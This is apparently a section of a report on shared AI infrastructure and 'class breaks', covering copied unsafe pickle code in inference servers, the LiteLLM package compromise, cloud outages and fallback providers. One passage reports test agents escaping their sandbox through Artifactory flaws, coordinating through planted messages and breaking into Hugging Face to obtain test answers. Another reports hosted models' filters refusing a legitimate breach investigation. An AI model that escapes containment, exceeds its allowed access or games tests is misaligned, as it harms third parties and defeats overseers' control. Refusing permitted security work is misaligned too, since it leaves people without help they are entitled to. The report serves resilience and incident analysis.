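The term class break fits a hosted model if an input that defeats one customer's product also defeats other customers' products. The attacker can then repeat the attack on each customer without breaking into the provider.

A flaw in a base model counts as a class break if an attacker who has beaten one adapted product can expect to beat the next in a reasonable number of attempts. The strengthened backdoor that still worked on 76 of 100 inputs would probably qualify. One that works 7 percent of the time would qualify only if attempts take little effort and nobody notices the failures.

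Most of the evidence on separately trained models concerns correlated failure without an attack, such as two models giving the same wrong answer about Colombian law. Some adversarial inputs, which people design to make a model misbehave, work on several models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models could fail together on the same input. An input that worked reliably on models from every major developer would be a full class break, and changing providers would not protect against it.

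## Shared AI tools, hosting and providers in use

Companies that use AI rely on the same models, the same programs to run them, the same packages to connect them to other software and the same clouds to host them. The best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 happened in these programs, packages and clouds. Some were class breaks, while in others a single service failed or an attacker took over the channel that delivers updates.

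### The layers under an AI product

An online shop might have an assistant that answers questions about orders. The shop's programmers wrote the application, probably using an agent framework, a library that lets a model work in steps and use tools such as the order database. The application may call the model through a gateway, which offers one interface to many companies' models. If the shop rents a hosted model, the provider manages the systems that run it. The shop can instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it on an inference server, a program that loads the model and answers requests.

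| Layer | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | One interface to many models | LiteLLM |
| Model | The answers | Claude, GLM-5.2 |
| Inference server | The program that runs the model | vLLM |
| Package manager | Ready-made code for all the other programs | Artifactory |
| Model repository | Models and datasets to download | Hugging Face |
| Cloud and network | Computers, storage and connections | Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare |
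| Chips | The calculations | Nvidia's processors |

Figures for how widely each layer is shared measure different things. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM at 15 to 20 million installations a week, many of them repeat installations by automated systems. Cloudflare has said that about 20 percent of the web runs through its network, according to FeedBagel's *Cloudflare Bot Management System Outage Temporarily Disrupts ChatGPT and Other Major Websites*. JFrog (2025), which makes Artifactory, claims more than 7,000 customers for its products, including most of the 100 largest US companies.

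A survey of British financial firms published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024 partly measures concentration among AI suppliers. The three most frequently named suppliers in each category accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 percent of the model providers and 33 percent of the data providers. The survey counted how often firms named a supplier, so it can't show how many firms would have to stop work if that supplier failed.

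### Unsafe code copied between inference servers

A large model often runs on several machines, and the parts of its inference server have to send each other data. Many servers did this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and packed the data in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Unpacking a pickle can run any code the sender put in it. That is acceptable when the sender is trusted, but these servers accepted messages over the network without checking who sent them.

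Oligo Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Programmers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed code from both.

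Each project had to make its own repair, and they chose different ones:

- Meta switched in October 2024 to JSON, a text format that holds data and no code.
- In May 2025, vLLM made a newer engine without the flaw its default, and Nvidia added a check that messages come from someone who knows a secret key.
- Modular replaced pickle with another data-only format in June 2025.

Oligo Security published its findings in November 2025, 13 months after Meta fixed Llama Stack. At that point, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve, a research project, was still vulnerable. A company that searched its dependency lists for Llama Stack would have missed the copied code in the other five projects.

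ShadowMQ was a class break. An attacker with a working method for one vulnerable vLLM server could expect it to work on others, and needed only small changes to use it on servers with the copied code. But the attacker had to be able to send the server a message, and many companies keep these servers behind a firewall. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. It didn't say how many of these connections were vulnerable, and ZeroMQ has many other uses. The severity of the original flaw is also in dispute, since The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

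### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package repository. They had gained access through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the attackers used stolen credentials to upload the packages directly, without changing the public source code. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from each machine that installed it and sent them to the attackers.

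Integrity360, a security company, reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware 69 minutes after the first upload, because a mistake in it made copies of the program multiply until their computer crashed. Attackers' mistakes also exposed the xz backdoor.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, and the times in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* imply almost three hours. PyPI, whose staff blocked the packages, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is probably the best figure. During that time users downloaded them over 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. Users normally install LiteLLM around 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations took the newest version. The rest had pinned an older one. There must have been fewer victims than downloads, since one automated system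 can download a package many times in an hour.

LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, as was its official container image, which used pinned versions. Companies that had never chosen LiteLLM could be affected if an agent framework they used installed it as a transitive dependency.

This was not a class break, because existing copies of LiteLLM had no exploitable flaw and a company that installed nothing that day was safe. The attackers took over one account and used it to reach everyone who fetched an update, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file reached its customers by accident. PyPI could easily stop the spread centrally, but victims still had to replace every secret stored on an affected machine. If those secrets included publishing credentials, the attackers could use them to poison more packages, a cycle that PyPI says continues as long as it is worthwhile for them. Similar malware appeared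 in telnyx, a communications package, after the same Trivy breach.

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages less than, say, three days old. Anyone with that setting would have avoided both attacks. A cooldown also delays urgent repairs, but update tools such as Dependabot largely avoid this problem by exempting security fixes. Security researchers scan new packages for PyPI, so some malware would still be found if everybody waited, although in this case it was discovered through a machine that had installed it.

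### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The test machines were not supposed to have internet access, but they could install packages from Artifactory. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and got out to the internet through it. They also left messages for each other on Artifactory, so an agent that discovered a method could share it with the rest.

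The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Between 9 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face through the servers that process uploaded datasets, then collected credentials for its databases and cloud accounts. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. They had also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions an account at another, unnamed service.

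Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the routes the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to change their access tokens as a precaution. Users had nothing else to repair, because the company found no tampering with public models or packages. The agents had broken into one service and could not repeat the attack elsewhere, so this was not a class break. If the agents had altered a popular model, the damage would have spread to everyone who downloaded it afterwards, as it did with LiteLLM.

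The flaws in Artifactory fit the definition of a class break because other companies run the same program. Like the hotel-lock flaw, they affected a narrower class than the full customer base. ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog fixed eight flaws and that the critical attack worked only on installations that allowed anonymous access, which is off by default.

JFrog repaired the cloud version of Artifactory for all customers at once, while companies that ran the software themselves had to install the update. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises the speed of the response and states that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". But according to OpenAI's timeline, its agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May and made themselves administrators on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day,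 but the staff on duty let the tests continue. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog only around 8 July, about six weeks after the agents first reached the internet.

### Outages at cloud and AI companies

The largest failures of shared AI services in this period were accidents, each at a single point of failure.

| Date | Service | Cause given | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Virginia region | Error in managing addresses | 15 hours 32 minutes |
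| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | Oversized configuration file | 5 hours 46 minutes, mostly restored after 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 September 2026 | Claude | Infrastructure problem | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 3 September 2026 | Grok | Failure at a computing centre in Memphis | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT | Routing error | Less than 2 hours 24 minutes |

The AWS outage started with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. Three copies of a program independently updated the list of DynamoDB's network addresses. One copy, running late, replaced the current list with an old one, and another then deleted the old list as obsolete. The database was intact, but programs could no longer find it. Services in other regions failed too, because they relied on the Virginia region (Sayer, 2025). The outage affected the AI search company Perplexity, among others.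 According to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, the outage-tracking service Downdetector received over 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations.

Cloudflare's failure resembled CrowdStrike's. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors. Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025) explains that the software reading the file had a fixed limit of 200 entries and crashed when the file exceeded it. ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected companies. Cloudflare's failure could therefore have cut off both services at once for a customer who kept one as a backup for the other.

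These outages may be getting more frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that days of heavy disruption at four AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted as heavy if users sent more than ten times the service's median number of daily reports. Part of the increase is probably due to user growth, because a service that gains many users will exceed that threshold more often even if it is no less reliable. According to NoCode.tech, ChatGPT's median number of reports fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026, but its largest spikes remained severe.

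### Repairing hosted and downloaded models

A provider can repair a hosted model for all its customers at once, but a bad change reaches them just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days.

Customers may also find it hard to tell that anything has changed. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server, another was a wrong server setting, and the third was a compiler error that affected one model for almost two weeks. Users' complaints did not point to a single cause, because customers did not all have the same fault and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

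The maker of an open-weight model can publish a better version and take down the old one, but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Other developers may have fine-tuned, compressed or renamed those copies. But a downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, and it keeps working when its maker's servers fail.

The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar such models from federal contract work and promote American ones, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. Their estimate is believable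 for a company that has fine-tuned a model and built many products on it. A company that calls an unmodified model through a gateway could probably replace it much sooner, though it would still have to retest every product. Both points apply equally to American open-weight models.

### What the authorities say

Financial regulators worry about banks depending on the same AI suppliers and models. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the largest economies, described two risks in a November 2024 report. Only a few companies supply the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models that banks need, so a failure at one supplier could disrupt many banks. Banks that use the same models and data may also trade, lend and set prices more alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England added that a weakness in a widely used model could make many firms misjudge the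 same risk.

These warnings are based more on reasoning than on data. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked comparable data.

NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI calls base models possible "single points of failure" because their flaws can spread to the systems built on them. This is closer to a class break than to an outage. A regulator could help banks withstand an outage by requiring them to have a second supplier, but that would not help with a flaw in a model that both suppliers had built on.

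### Whether a second provider helps

A contract with another AI company often protects against an outage. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* reports that Gemini and Claude stayed mostly stable during one ChatGPT failure, so ChatGPT users had alternatives.

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all disrupted for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. That period runs from OpenAI's first notice to Claude's recovery, so it may include time after ChatGPT had started working again. Duke University offers its staff both OpenAI and Claude, and its service log, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), records problems with both on the same day.

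For comparison, Notebookcheck cites OpenAI's own figure of 99.64 percent availability for ChatGPT, which amounts to almost eight hours of downtime in 90 days. If a second provider were equally reliable and failed independently, both would be down together for less than two minutes in the same period. At that rate, 93 minutes of overlap would take more than 13 years to accumulate. Still, one morning of overlapping outages is weak evidence that the companies' failures are connected, because people noticed it only for being unusual.

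Nobody has found a common cause for the overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers' status pages do not establish a shared cloud or network failure. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologized to "compute partners" affected by the failure in Memphis, so other companies evidently use that centre, but it did not name them. OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's failure, which began more than an hour after Claude's. That timing would also fit Claude's users switching to ChatGPT and overloading it, but Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports no verified evidence that traffic from Claude has brought ChatGPT down.

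How much a fallback provider helps depends on what it shares with the main one. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.4 percent of the time, and a quarter of that downtime comes from a cloud they both use. Both will then be down together about 0.1 percent of the time, so the fallback cuts the customer's downtime by a factor of four. If the providers had nothing in common, it would cut downtime by a factor of 250.

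The switching mechanism can also fail. According to Akamai, an AWS competitor, some companies couldn't carry out their emergency plans during the AWS outage because the plans relied on AWS controls that were also down. Gateways such as LiteLLM can switch models automatically, but they need the keys for every provider. A company that had installed LiteLLM to depend less on any one AI company could have lost all those keys at once in March 2026.

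Different providers may also have the same rules. After the July breach, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse the intruder's 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. For some companies, a downloaded model is therefore a better fallback than a second hosted one, even though nobody can repair it for them.

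A fallback that nobody has tested may not work. Ticong suggests switching off the main model for a while and checking whether employees can finish the same tasks without asking for new access or rewriting their instructions. Improvising during an outage carries its own risks. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions companies should ask after the Cloudflare failure, including whether anyone moved work to unapproved services and whether temporary accounts and connections set up that day are still open.
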